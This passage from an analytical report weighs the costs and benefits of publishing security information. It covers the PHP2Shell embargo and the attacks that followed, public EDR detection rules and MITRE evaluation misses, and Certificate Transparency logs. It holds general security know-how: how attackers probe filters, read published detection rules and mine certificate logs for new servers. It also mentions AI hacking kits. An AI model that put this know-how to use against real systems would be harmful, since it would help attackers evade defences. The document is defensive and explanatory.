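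Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he decided on the early release after talking to several other researchers, and that he gave the fix to the public as well as to paying customers. The PHP Foundation accused the company of ignoring weeks of coordination, since anyone could now compare the repaired software with the old version to find the flaw, while most users had nothing to install. In a second post, also titled *PHP2Shell*, Fastly similarly complained that another vendor had switched on a visible filter across its network too soon, because attackers can probe a filter to learn what it blocks. Fastly competes with other filtering companies and so has an interest in the complaint, but its reasoning is sound. Attack attempts had begun more than five hours before Chainguard's release, so the release cannot have started them. It is unknown whether it sped up later ones.

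Exploitation attempts rose sharply after the official announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as counting thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions.

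Few of these attempts did any harm. In about a third of the traffic that Fastly stored from tools named after the flaws, the senders identified themselves as defenders checking whether machines had the patch. The security firm Sophos withdrew its first report of a successful break-in, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and experts quoted there said the attack was much harder to carry out on a live system than in a demonstration.

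From 30 October, however, attackers used the flaws against security gateways made by Check Point and installed back doors and destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Suspected Chinese hackers also broke into a network linked to the American government. The reported successful attacks thus came after the patch, on machines that did not have it.

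### Shorter delays or tighter secrecy

AI has raised *h*, the number of hostile uses, because more people find a flaw while it is secret and more can use it once it is public. Its effect on *d*, the share of attempts that defenders stop, is less clear. Google reports that attackers who use AI tools work faster but less stealthily, leaving traffic that investigators can recognise. The FBI found that a free AI hacking kit called ARTEX was similarly conspicuous, but some of its attacks went from choosing a target to administrator-level control in under three hours, which leaves defenders little time to react.

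The part of repair that matters most, installing the patch, has hardly become faster. AI can help find a flaw and write the patch, but it doesn't install it on other people's servers.

To see what this means for embargoes, it helps to split the repair time into *E*, the days of embargo, and *I*, the days between publication and installation. With *f* at zero, the formula becomes

**expected harmful events = (1 − *d*)(*hₑE* + *hₚI*)**

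where *hₑ* is the number of hostile uses per day during the embargo and *hₚ* the number after publication. Another day of embargo costs *hₑ*. It is worth having if it shortens the public exposure by more than *hₑ* ÷ *hₚ* days, for instance because the vendor finishes the patch or the distributors get their versions ready.

Suppose attackers use a flaw once a day under embargo and 1,000 times a day after publication (both figures are invented). An extra day of embargo is then justified if it shortens public exposure by at least a thousandth of a day, or about a minute and a half. If AI raises use during the embargo to 100 times a day and changes nothing else, the extra day has to save 2.4 hours. But if AI also raises use after publication a hundredfold, the threshold drops back to a minute and a half. An equal increase in attacks before and after publication therefore gives no reason to change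 the length of the embargo, although it makes each day in both periods a hundred times as harmful. This is related to Anderson's result that changes affecting both sides equally cancel out.

Cloudflare's counts suggest what the ratio was in October. If "thousands" was 5,000 and "hundreds of thousands" was 300,000, attempts rose from 500 an hour to 150,000 an hour, or 300 times. On those numbers, an extra day of embargo had to shorten the public attacks by about five minutes to be worthwhile. This was after the leak, when the flaw was no longer a well-kept secret. However, the counts treat all attempts alike. An attacker with a secret flaw can pick the most valuable targets, which have no patch to install, while many of the public attempts were junk or friendly scanning. If one secret attempt does as much harm as 100 public ones, the extra day has to shorten the public attacks by eight hours.

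An embargo can still easily meet that test while people are using it to prepare. PHP seems to have reasoned this way when the CVE numbers leaked. It moved the release forward by one day but still left distributors most of a day to prepare, so that they could offer the update to all their users at once. A day when the report sits in a queue brings no benefit and still carries the full *hₑ*, and AI has made those days more dangerous. The patch for PHP2Shell came 71 days after Calif's report, well inside the 90-day limit. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that work on the underlying problem had "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months" since 2024, at a foundation with one full-time employee. A shorter deadline would have put more pressure on that employee without giving her any help.

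So Anand's advice to shorten the delay is right for vendors that have the staff but are slow to use them. Arora and colleagues' result suggests that pressure works on such vendors. For a project run by volunteers, a deadline shorter than the time the patch needs only moves days from *E* to *I*, where each day is far more harmful. Funding and engineers would reduce both *E* and *I*.

Tighter secrecy can prevent leaks like those from the consultant's post and Calif's video, but it can't prevent independent discovery, which ended the Dirty Frag embargo and may have been behind the attempt of 17 October. Akamai, defending the existing system, points out that embargoes are not legally binding and work because the participants want them to. That is a reason to tell fewer people, to tell them later, and to state the embargo condition in every message that passes on the secret.

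Defenders outside the circle can still prepare if they know when a fix will be released. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) reported that PHP's advance notice gave a release time and a severity rating but did not describe the flaws or list the affected versions. Administrators were to assume that every installation was at risk, find out where they ran PHP and have someone ready to update it. Such a notice shortens *I* while giving an AI agent very little information about where to look. PHP's notice also caused a scare, in which governments and hospitals took websites offline before the update was available.

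Publication helps least on machines that will never get the patch. By one estimate, nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer repairs, though some distributors patch old versions themselves. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controls, said that most of its systems that failed in cyberattacks on French supermarkets in October were older models that no longer received patches. India's cyber-security agency has asked organisations to fix flaws under active attack within 12 hours where feasible, but the owners of such machines have no patch to install. For them, *I* runs until they replace the machine. Until then, they can only disconnect it or put a filter in front of it that detects the attack.

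## Security products: published detection rules and published misses

Detection products are software that monitors computers for signs of an intruder. The filters that shield unpatched machines are a simple kind. Larger products work inside an organisation's network, on the assumption that some attackers will get in. A gap in one of these products is a monitoring gap for every organisation that relies on it, and a full description of what the product detects also shows what it misses. Some companies still publish the rules their products use, and for several years most of the big ones let an outside tester publish the attacks their products had missed.

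### From an event to an alert

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products run a small program, called a sensor, on each laptop and server. The sensor records events, such as a program starting, a file changing or the machine connecting to an internet address. The product compares these records with rules that describe patterns common in attacks and rare in ordinary work, for example a word processor downloading a program and running it. If the records match a rule, the product alerts an analyst, who decides what to do. Many products can also block the action automatically.

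Each stage can fail. If a machine has no sensor, or the sensor doesn't record a certain kind of event, analysts have nothing to search, as in the car park's north stairwell. If the sensor records the event but no rule matches it, an analyst might find it months later but gets no alert at the time, just as the guard gets none when someone lies on the ramp. An alert can also come too late, like the morning review of the roof camera's footage.

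*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from a 2022 test in which a Word document downloaded and started malicious software. Of 22 products, 19 had blocked the attack by the time its purpose was obvious. Two blocked it only after that and one never did, although all three had recorded the connected steps.

Vendors can't close every gap by writing more rules, because much of what intruders do looks like an administrator's normal work, and a rule broad enough to catch all of it would raise too many false alarms for analysts to handle. *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, cites a December 2025 survey in which 73 per cent of respondents named false alarms as their biggest challenge, up from 64 per cent a year earlier.

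The remaining gaps are large. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports on attacks that Picus Labs simulated in working corporate networks in the first half of 2026. Defences blocked 69 per cent of the simulated actions overall, but only 37 per cent of those taken after the attacker was inside the network. Picus sells such simulations, so it has an interest in finding gaps.

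As with software flaws, accidents hardly matter for security products, so publishing is justified only if it speeds up repair or increases *d*, the share of attacks that defenders catch.

### Open detection rules

In 2020 the software company Elastic published the repository where its staff write detection rules and invited outsiders to contribute. It later reported more than 1,100 public rules. Over 760 of them search logs from across an organisation, and the rest run on individual machines. The Sigma project also publishes rules from many contributors, but its rules are not tied to one product. Contributors write them in a common format, and users convert them into the search language of their own product.

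Suppose an analyst investigating a break-in finds a record of an intruder's action that raised no alert. She can write a query that matches the action and run it against normal activity to see what else it catches. To offer the query to Elastic as a detection rule, she adds a description, the noise to expect, the known false alarms and advice for whoever receives the alert. She signs a licence agreement, runs automated tests and submits the rule. Elastic's staff review it, may ask for changes, and include it in a release. As Elastic described the process in 2020, customers then got a prompt to install new rules when they upgraded the product. An analyst who has noticed a miss but can't write the rule can post a description for others to work on.

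This can be much quicker than repairing a physical gap, but it works only if the sensor recorded the event. Otherwise, somebody has to change the sensor first. The process also has no embargo, so anyone can read the analyst's proposal as soon as she posts it, and attackers may learn of the gap before any customer has the rule.

Elastic went further in *Continued leadership in open and transparent security*, a post announcing that it would publish the full set of rules its endpoint product uses to block attacks. Most vendors kept such rules secret, and Elastic argued that this left customers unable to judge what they had bought. A customer who can read the rules can check them against the attacks it fears most and write its own rules for any they miss. Customers then become friendly detectors, and *d* can rise before the vendor has repaired anything.

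Elastic also answered three objections. The first was that critics might use the rules to embarrass the company, and Elastic said it would welcome that. The second was that competitors might copy the rules. Elastic accepted this as a downside of raising everyone's security, and added that its advantage also lay in the system that runs the rules. The third was that attackers would find it easier to get past the product, and Elastic replied that they would get the rules anyway. Elastic sells the product and advertises its openness, so its confident answer about attackers needs checking.

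### How long a rule stays secret

Attackers can buy security products and study them, which weakens Swire's argument that surveillance is the clear case for secrecy. His example is a hidden camera, but an attacker who buys a detection product can see both the product and the alerts it raises. Thousands of customers also use the same product, so its rules are a poor secret by Kerckhoffs's principle.

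But a secret can still be worth keeping for a while even if it eventually gets out. Elastic's reply shows at most that a determined group will eventually learn the rules, not that every group will, or that they will do so before the vendor has changed the rules.

Suppose ten groups of attackers would use a gap in a security product if they knew of it, and the vendor will close it in ten weeks if nobody publishes anything. Two of the groups study the product and find the gap after a week, so they have nine weeks each to use it, or 18 group-weeks in total. The other eight never find it. If the vendor instead publishes its rules and all ten groups spot the gap on the first day, publication reduces use only if it gets the gap closed in less than 1.8 weeks. If only four of the ten have the skill to use what they read, the limit is 4.5 weeks.

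The result depends mostly on how many attackers can use a published rule but could not have worked it out from the product. AI may be reducing that number, as it has already helped attackers build attacks from published patches faster. If all ten groups could find the gap on their own in a week, secrecy would allow 90 group-weeks of use, and publication would reduce that use as long as it got the gap closed more than a week sooner.

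Some rules also take attackers more effort to adapt to than others. Elastic says it prefers rules that recognise behaviour attackers can hardly avoid, and that it puts several layers of protection behind each one. Reading such a rule helps an attacker less than reading one that recognises a single known program. However, Elastic's contributors may submit narrower rules where behaviour is hard to detect, so a public collection will contain both kinds.

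Endgame, a security company that Elastic bought in 2019, had been more willing to admit that publishing can help attackers. In *Why we release our security research*, a post Elastic carried over from Endgame's site, Endgame's researchers discussed a machine-learning model they had published for recognising malicious files. They wrote that giving an adversary the equivalent of the model's source code "certainly can aid an attacker", but they released it because they thought researchers and defenders would gain more. They said that turning another tool they had published into a working attack would take a lot of effort and that attackers had easier options.

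Publishing a product's rules also doesn't reveal how a particular customer has configured it. Customers choose which machines get a sensor, which logs to keep, which alerts to silence and which rules of their own to add. An attacker who has read every public rule still has to guess at these choices, and a customer can change them without waiting for the vendor. But silencing an alert often creates a gap, so a customer has good reason to review the alerts it has silenced even if it never publishes them.

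### What MITRE publishes

MITRE, an American non-profit corporation that runs research centres for government agencies, maintains a catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. Since 2018 it has run ATT&CK Evaluations, a programme that uses the catalogue to test detection products. Trifiletti describes the procedure in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. MITRE's staff choose a real group of attackers and study its tools and habits. They build a model network, break into it as that group would, and work out what a defender should be able to detect during the attack. Vendors volunteer their products for testing.

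MITRE then publishes a result for each product at each step of the attack. The categories in the 2022 round, which Shen and colleagues describe, match the ways monitoring can fail.

| MITRE's result | What happened | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The machine had no sensor | Not recorded |
| None | The sensor produced no data showing the event | Not recorded |
| Telemetry | The product recorded the event but did not mark it as malicious | Not recognised |
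| General, tactic or technique | The product raised an alert, with increasing detail about the purpose and method | None, if the alert came in time |
| Delayed (added to another result) | The alert came well after the event | Noticed late |
| Configuration change (added to another result) | The alert came only after the vendor adjusted the product | Missed with the original settings |

MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* presents the exercise as a collaboration with each vendor rather than a competition. MITRE gives no overall score, so vendors calculate their own, usually flattering ones. After the 2020 round, CrowdStrike claimed to have detected all 20 steps of the attack. Shen and colleagues point out that those steps contained 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of these entirely and raised no alarm for 88 of the other 152.

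Vendors also learn months ahead which attacker group MITRE will use, so they can tune their products for it. IT-Administrator calls the evaluation an open-book test for this reason. Vendors can change settings during the test too, as long as MITRE labels the results. A marketing manager at the security company Exabeam described a "MITRE mode", a set-up that nobody would use in a real network. A good result therefore shows that the vendor can make its product detect a known attacker, but the product may detect less with a customer's ordinary settings.

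For years MITRE counted only detections, so a vendor could improve its published results by raising alerts about nearly everything. In 2024 it began to include harmless activity in its tests that should not set off an alert. That round covered two kinds of ransomware and North Korean malware for Macs. CyberScoop reported that the 19 vendors differed widely in detection rates and in how well they told attacks from harmless activity. One product produced more than a million alerts in three scenarios, according to an analysis by the research firm Forrester that IT-Administrator cites.

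The 2025 round, which MITRE (2025) published that December, had 11 participants and two scenarios. One imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks staff into giving up access and then moves through cloud services. MITRE had never before tested products on a cloud attack. The other imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group that uses its own malware.

IT-Administrator applied a strict count to the raw results, counting a step as detected only if the product gave an alert in one of the two most detailed categories without a prior change of settings. By this count, three products detected 89 or 90 of the 90 steps and raised no false alarms. The median product detected 33 and the weakest 10. The cloud attack was much harder to detect, with a median of 21 out of 62 steps, compared with 19 out of 28 for the espionage attack. One product detected no steps of the cloud attack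 but 23 of the espionage attack.

Sophos, which took part, announced 100 per cent detection coverage. SecurityWeek quoted a warning that vendors who claim 100 per cent are probably showing only the favourable results, using unrealistic settings or treating the test as a contest. By IT-Administrator's count, three products came close, so such a claim isn't always wrong. Buyers can check it only because MITRE also publishes the misses. Customers of the product that detected almost nothing in the cloud can learn from the same data that they need another way to monitor their cloud accounts.

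### Improvement without a clear cause

Products did better in later rounds. Shen and colleagues compared the 2020 and 2022 results and found that the average share of recorded steps that set off an alert rose from 69.8 to 85.5 per cent. One of the weakest products, from the Korean company AhnLab, improved from recording 52 per cent of the steps to 76 per cent.

The comparison can't show whether publication helped, although vendors could read their misses and feared for their sales, because other things changed too. The two rounds used different attacks, MITRE changed how it counted detections, and some vendors joined or dropped out. The average share of steps recorded stayed at about 80 per cent. One technique was visible to every product in 2020 and to only one of 30 in 2022, apparently because MITRE's testers carried it out differently. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer,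 said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that nobody should use the rounds to measure progress over time.

Clancy also said that vendors upgrade their products both to prepare for the test and after getting their results. They may therefore make many of their fixes before the public sees any misses. If so, the prospect of publication prompts much of the improvement, but mainly against the methods of whichever group MITRE has announced. In 2022 the products still did worst on actions that resemble ordinary work.

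Vendors' own accounts add little. Field Effect (2026), a Canadian security company, said lessons from its 2024 evaluation were still improving its product. But it also said it had detected 100 per cent of the steps in that evaluation, so it would have had few misses to learn from.

The evidence about attackers is weaker still. Elastic gave no cases or counts to show that attackers get the rules anyway, and those who fear that publication helps attackers need documented cases too. Attackers could use MITRE's results to look up what a target's product had missed, but those results describe an earlier version tested in MITRE's own network, and by then the vendor has had a chance to repair it. The effects of publication on attackers and defenders have not been measured well. To measure the effect on attackers, someone would need records of break-ins before and after a rule became public, and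 a way to tell attackers who had read the rule from those who had studied the product. To measure the effect on defenders, a tester could rerun an old attack and compare the misses it had published with others it had reported only to the vendor.

### The vendors that left in 2025

Participation in MITRE's main evaluation fell from about 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. Microsoft said it wanted its resources for its own security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) similarly put its product and engineering work first, though it called itself a strong supporter of MITRE. Palo Alto Networks said it was changing the focus of its engineering and testing resources.

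Clancy agreed that the evaluation takes a lot of staff time and gave Infosecurity Magazine two further explanations. MITRE tries to make the test harder every year and may have gone too far in 2025, and it had not kept up a forum where vendors helped set the test's aims. A product manager at another vendor cited the new counts of alerts and the unfamiliar cloud scenario. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the tests "vendor theater" and said companies spent heavily on them for publicity without real gains in security. CrowdStrike did not take part in the 2024 round but returned in 2025.

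Palo Alto Networks said it had detected every step in the previous two evaluations, in full detail and without delays. A vendor with a perfect record has little to gain from another round and could lose that record in public. That may not be why Palo Alto Networks left, but any voluntary programme that publishes misses has this weakness, because vendors can avoid the publicity by not taking part. MITRE has since set up an advisory council and said it would revive the forum.

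Palo Alto Networks still takes part in outside testing. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, lists it with CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Sophos and Broadcom among the first participants in PIVOT, a test run by the British company SE Labs. According to SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*, the company doesn't reveal which groups it imitates until testing ends, so vendors can't prepare for a named attacker as they can with MITRE. SE Labs planned to finish testing in October 2026 and publish in January 2027. It also promised to show vendors their results first so they could find their gaps, which gives them some of the benefit of an embargo.

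Another tester, AV-Comparatives (2026), publishes less. It named the nine products that passed its detection test in May 2026, including Palo Alto Networks', and gave private feedback to the vendors that failed. Those vendors can still fix their products, and attackers don't learn which ones failed. But a buyer can't tell a product that failed from one that never entered, and customers of a failed product don't know to watch for what it misses.

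## Web certificate logs: a public record read by owners and attackers

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a public record of web certificates. Anyone can search it for certificates that should not exist, but attackers can also use it to find new websites, sometimes before the owners have finished setting them up. The companies that issue certificates can't easily leave CT the way a security vendor can leave MITRE's tests, because Chrome and several other browsers show an error when a certificate carries no proof that its issuer sent it to the record.

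### What a certificate proves

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it uses the site's certificate to check that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank and not to someone intercepting the connection. The certificate is a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that whoever asked for it controls the name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities, called a root store, and accept a certificate signed by any of them.

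An authority can therefore sign a certificate for a bank that has never dealt with it. Anyone who holds the certificate and its key can pose as the bank to customers whose traffic they can intercept, and those customers see nothing unusual. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of certificates, including some for Google's domains. *Uninvited Guests* (Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis, 2022) reports that attackers used the Google certificates to intercept the connections of many Iranian users.

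Google had a monitoring gap because it had no record of the certificates that other companies issued in its name. Certificate Transparency (CT) closes this gap by publishing the certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that CT does not directly prevent wrong issuance, but lets people detect it afterwards.

### How the logs work

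*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual steps for logging a certificate. The certificate authority sends a draft, called a precertificate, to a log run by a company such as Google or Cloudflare. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to including the entry, and the authority embeds the timestamp in the final certificate. Many browsers require timestamps from at least two logs. Services called monitors read the new entries and alert domain owners when their names appear. An owner who never asked for a certificate can press the authority to revoke it, which means declaring it invalid before it expires.

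The logs are append-only, so an operator may add entries but never change or remove them. Readers can check this with a hash tree. A hash function, written H here, turns any file into a short string, and nobody can in practice find a second file that gives the same string. Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

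***ab* = H(*a*, *b*), *cd* = H(*c*, *d*), root = H(*ab*, *cd*)**

The operator signs and publishes the root. If the operator later removes or alters B, then *b*, *ab* and the root all change, so the new root no longer matches the one readers saved.

To prove that C is in the log, the operator only has to supply *d* and *ab*. The reader computes *c* from the certificate, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, combines that with *ab*, and compares the result with the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30. If the operator later adds E and F to the original four entries, the new root is H(old root, *ef*). Anyone who kept the old root can use *ef* to confirm that the first four entries are still there unchanged.

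The tree doesn't stop an operator from showing different roots to different readers, who would have to compare the roots to find out. The operator also signs the promise to log a certificate before adding it, and could then fail to add it. *SoK* (2022), a review of how people audit these promises, reports that most individual clients do not check whether a promised certificate is in the log.

Certificate authorities were slow to log certificates until browsers forced them to. Chrome required logging from January 2015 for Extended Validation certificates, for which the authority also checks the organisation behind the site. Google planned to extend the rule to all new certificates from October 2017, then postponed the change to April 2018. Scheitle and colleagues show that the largest authorities sharply increased their logging only in the last weeks before that deadline.

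### How Symantec lost the browsers' trust

Symantec, an American security company, ran several certificate authorities under names such as VeriSign and Thawte. SecurityWeek reported that in September 2015 Google learned that the logs contained a Thawte precertificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec investigated and admitted to 23 unauthorised test certificates affecting five organisations. Writing for Google in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Sleevi (2015) said that Google had found several more "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

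Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* reports that since April 2009, Symantec's staff had been testing their systems by using keys that browsers trusted to issue certificates with other people's domain names on them. An outside reader of the public logs took a few minutes to find certificates that Symantec's first investigation had missed, even though the logs were incomplete because Chrome then required logging only for Extended Validation certificates. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

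That requirement probably exposed the next case. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who founded the certificate-monitoring company SSLMate, reported certificates for example.com that Symantec had issued in July 2016. Wilson reproduces his report in *Symantec*, an entry in Mozilla's public bug tracker. The domain's owner had told Ayer that it had not authorised the certificates. Ayer had also found many certificates for an organisation called "test" in "test, Korea", and doubted that it existed. TechTarget gives the final count as nine certificates with at least one unchecked domain name and 99 with an unchecked company name.

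Symantec had already revoked the nine certificates when Ayer found them, so his report hardly shortened the time they were valid, but it mattered as evidence about Symantec. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation that followed revealed that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security deficiencies there. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and scheduled the rest for October. Firefox followed a similar timetable, and Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

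The repair therefore took 21 months from Ayer's post, mostly to give website owners time to get new certificates. Symantec risked more than a vendor that does badly in a MITRE test and loses some sales, because the browser makers who read the evidence could also shut it out of the market by rejecting its certificates. None of these accounts describes an attack that used a Symantec test certificate. They show that logging exposed carelessness, but we can only infer whether it prevented any harm.

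### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites for millions of devices. Anyone able to impersonate the service could see which sites people were looking up and send them to false ones. Between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. All twelve were in public logs. Cloudflare's timeline lists when each was issued and revoked, and the certificates fall into three groups.

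| Certificates | Issued | Time until Fina revoked them |
|---|---|---|
| Five | February 2024 to July 2025 | 1 to 33 minutes |
| Four | September 2024 to June 2025 | 19 to 42 days |
| Three | May to August 2025 | 9 to 102 days |

Fina said it had made the certificates for internal testing and had entered the wrong address. It revoked nine of them before any public report, yet kept issuing new ones. Someone posted about the problem on Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after Fina issued the first certificate. The last three certificates were still valid that day. Going by the dates in the timeline, at least one unrevoked certificate existed on about 144 days in total.

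Cloudflare failed to notice the mistake, even though it operates logs and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to mistakes of this kind. It gave three reasons. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It had too little filtering to separate suspicious certificates from the huge number it legitimately obtains. It also had not turned on alerts for all its domains, because they were so noisy. Two people then reported the problem through Cloudflare's official channel, on 2 and 3 September, and staff misjudged both reports.

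The response was quick once the right team saw a message on a public mailing list. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, and Fina revoked the last one the next morning. If an alert had led Fina to revoke each of the seven long-lived certificates within a day, the 144 days would have been reduced to about seven days.

Even this late discovery took some luck, because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. Browsers require logging, but most programs that look up addresses do not, so they would still have accepted the certificates. The danger was limited because the root stores of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not include Fina, though Microsoft's did. An attacker would also have needed a certificate's private key and a way to intercept the traffic. Cloudflare found no sign of abuse, but it admits it cannot reliably detect some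 kinds of interception, and it could not verify Fina's statement that the keys had never left Fina's control.

Publishing a record increases *d*, the share of events that somebody catches in time, only if someone reads it and knows what to look for. Many owners rely on monitoring services to read the logs, but nothing in the system guarantees that those services work correctly (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Noisy alerts cause the same trouble here as in security products.

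### Who visits a newly logged site

People looking for new websites read the logs much more diligently. To identify them, Scheitle and colleagues created eleven hostnames (full server names, such as mail.example.com) in April 2018, each containing twelve random characters so that nobody could guess it. They obtained a certificate for each hostname, told nobody, and recorded who queried the names or connected to the servers. The first query for each name arrived between 73 seconds and about three minutes after the log entry. Nine of the eleven servers received their first web connection within roughly one to two hours, and the other two received theirs days later.

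Most of this activity was harmless or at least ambiguous. One regular visitor belonged to Spamhaus, which tracks abuse on the internet. But one machine tested 30 ports (the numbered connection points through which a server offers its services) on the researchers' servers. It was on a network whose operator was known for ignoring complaints, and the researchers thought it was probably hostile.

Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with 4,657 certificates over ten weeks from November 2021. Some hostnames contained a well-known brand, such as "paypal-reviews", to attract people hunting for fraudulent sites. Others contained terms such as "wp-admin", which suggests a server running WordPress. A third group used fruits, vegetables and colours. On average, the first request came 5.9 minutes after the certificate, and the fastest came after 12 seconds.

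The decoys received 1.5 million requests from 31,898 internet addresses, or about 320 requests per hostname. More than a fifth of the requests came from one address and were for the same page, probably sent by a badly configured fraud-detection program. The share of traffic that was malicious depends on what one counts.

| Sign of malice | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Address appeared on a public blocklist | about 1,400 addresses | 4.5% |
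| Address tried to log in to a decoy service | 675 addresses | about 2% |
| Address sent a request of a known malicious type | 272 addresses | 0.9% |
| Group of addresses with the same list of requests made at least one malicious request | 105 of 539 groups | 19% |

These figures could be too low, because every decoy showed the same plain page explaining the study, which gave attackers little reason to continue. In *Good Bot, Bad Bot*, Li and colleagues ran 100 decoy sites with real web software for seven months and classed about 27 per cent of the visiting addresses as clearly malicious, though those visitors may not have found the sites through the logs. The figures could also be too high, because defenders send suspicious requests too. During the study that planted the hostnames, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used program. Three addresses sent attack code to the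 planted hostnames, and two of them belonged to organisations that fight abuse.

It is harder to tell whether attackers would have found the servers without the logs, since they also scan the internet by trying numerical addresses one after another. Less than 2 per cent of the source addresses in the study contacted servers both by numerical address and by a hostname from the logs, so the logs seem to bring visitors that a server would not otherwise get. But 181 addresses sent Log4j attacks directly to the servers' numerical addresses, starting two days before the first attempts on the hostnames, so attackers in a hurry evidently didn't need the logs.

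Trying addresses one by one may not stay good enough for attackers, because IPv6, the newer internet address system, has far too many. Scheitle and colleagues expect attackers to depend more on the logs as IPv6 spreads. Guessing hostnames is a poor substitute for using the logs. The researchers compared the logs with a popular hacking tool's list of 101,000 likely hostname parts and found only 16 in both. When they instead combined common parts from the logs with known domains, they discovered 18.8 million working hostnames they had not seen before.

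Defenders also gain something from this speed, because fraudulent sites need certificates and so appear in the logs. Using simple text searches, Scheitle and colleagues found more than 126,000 names that imitated Apple, PayPal and three other services.

### Proposals to hide hostnames

Companies objected early that the logs would reveal the layout of their networks and the names of unreleased products. Symantec ran a special log called Deneb to hide part of each name. Most proposals were to redact the private part of a name by replacing it with a question mark. Sleevi (2016), in *Policy Discussion*, set out the options for Chrome. Unlimited redaction was unacceptable because an entry for "*.?.com" could refer to almost any company and would be useless to a monitor.

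The compromise he described would have kept two labels visible before the ending, such as ".com". A company could log top.secret.example.com as "?.secret.example.com", but not as "?.?.example.com". Showing only "example.com" would reveal too little, because "?.example.com" could stand for the main website, the mail server or a test machine, which different teams may run. An owner would have had to put the servers it wanted to hide under a separate name. Ben Laurie, one of the designers of CT, suggested letting domain owners set their own policy and ask for the revocation of certificates that hid too much.

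Nobody found a good answer to what became known as the recourse problem. If the owner of example.com sees an unfamiliar redacted entry under its domain, it has to ask the certificate authority for the full name, and that authority may have wrongly issued the certificate. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction* explains that letting the certificate's holder object to revealing the name would allow an attacker who holds one to obstruct the real owner. Without a right to object, though, a stranger posing as the owner may be able to uncover names that the company legitimately wants to hide.

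Mozilla's summary also lists the objections that authorities might redact everything by default, that hostnames leak in other ways, and that a single unredacted copy in any log would reveal the name permanently. People had already found examples of this. The technical proposal by Stradling and Messeri (2017), in *Certificate Transparency*, expired that year without becoming a standard. Several authorities announced a new attempt in November 2017, according to *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction*. Stradling wrote in the same thread that he would resume work only if Google's concerns were being resolved and others helped.

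Site owners can reduce this risk in several ways. A wildcard certificate for *.example.com covers every server directly under that name without listing any of them, but anyone who steals its key can impersonate them all. Companies can also set up a private authority for internal machines, or configure Chrome on their own computers to accept certain unlogged certificates. Entrust, which sells certificates, recommended both approaches in *Certificate Transparency Deployment in 2017* (2016). At no cost, owners can also follow Kondracki and colleagues' advice to finish and test a site's security before requesting its certificate.

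### Weighing the logs

The formula (*h* + *f*)(1 − *d*)*T* has to be applied twice here, because the logs reduce harm from wrongly issued certificates but may increase harm from attacks on new servers.

For certificates, *T* is unusually well known, since the public can see when an authority issued and revoked each one. Known cases, including Symantec's thousands and Fina's twelve, also give a minimum for the number of mistakes. Most of these mistakes are accidents that publication doesn't cause, and publication doesn't help an attacker obtain a false certificate, so *h* should not rise. We can only guess at *d* and the harm itself, because nobody knows how many bad certificates remain unnoticed in the logs, as Fina's did, and a mistaken certificate hurts no one unless somebody uses it.

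For servers, *h* is known only in part. The experiments show how fast visitors arrive and roughly how many look hostile, but nobody could break into the decoys, so the experiments don't measure how many real sites attackers have entered because of the logs. Here *T* is the time a server spends online with a weakness, which its owner can control much more than a certificate authority's mistakes. An owner who secures the server before requesting the certificate removes most of the initial danger. The log entry is permanent, though, so attackers can still use it to find the server when someone discovers a new flaw in widely used software, as happened with Log4j.

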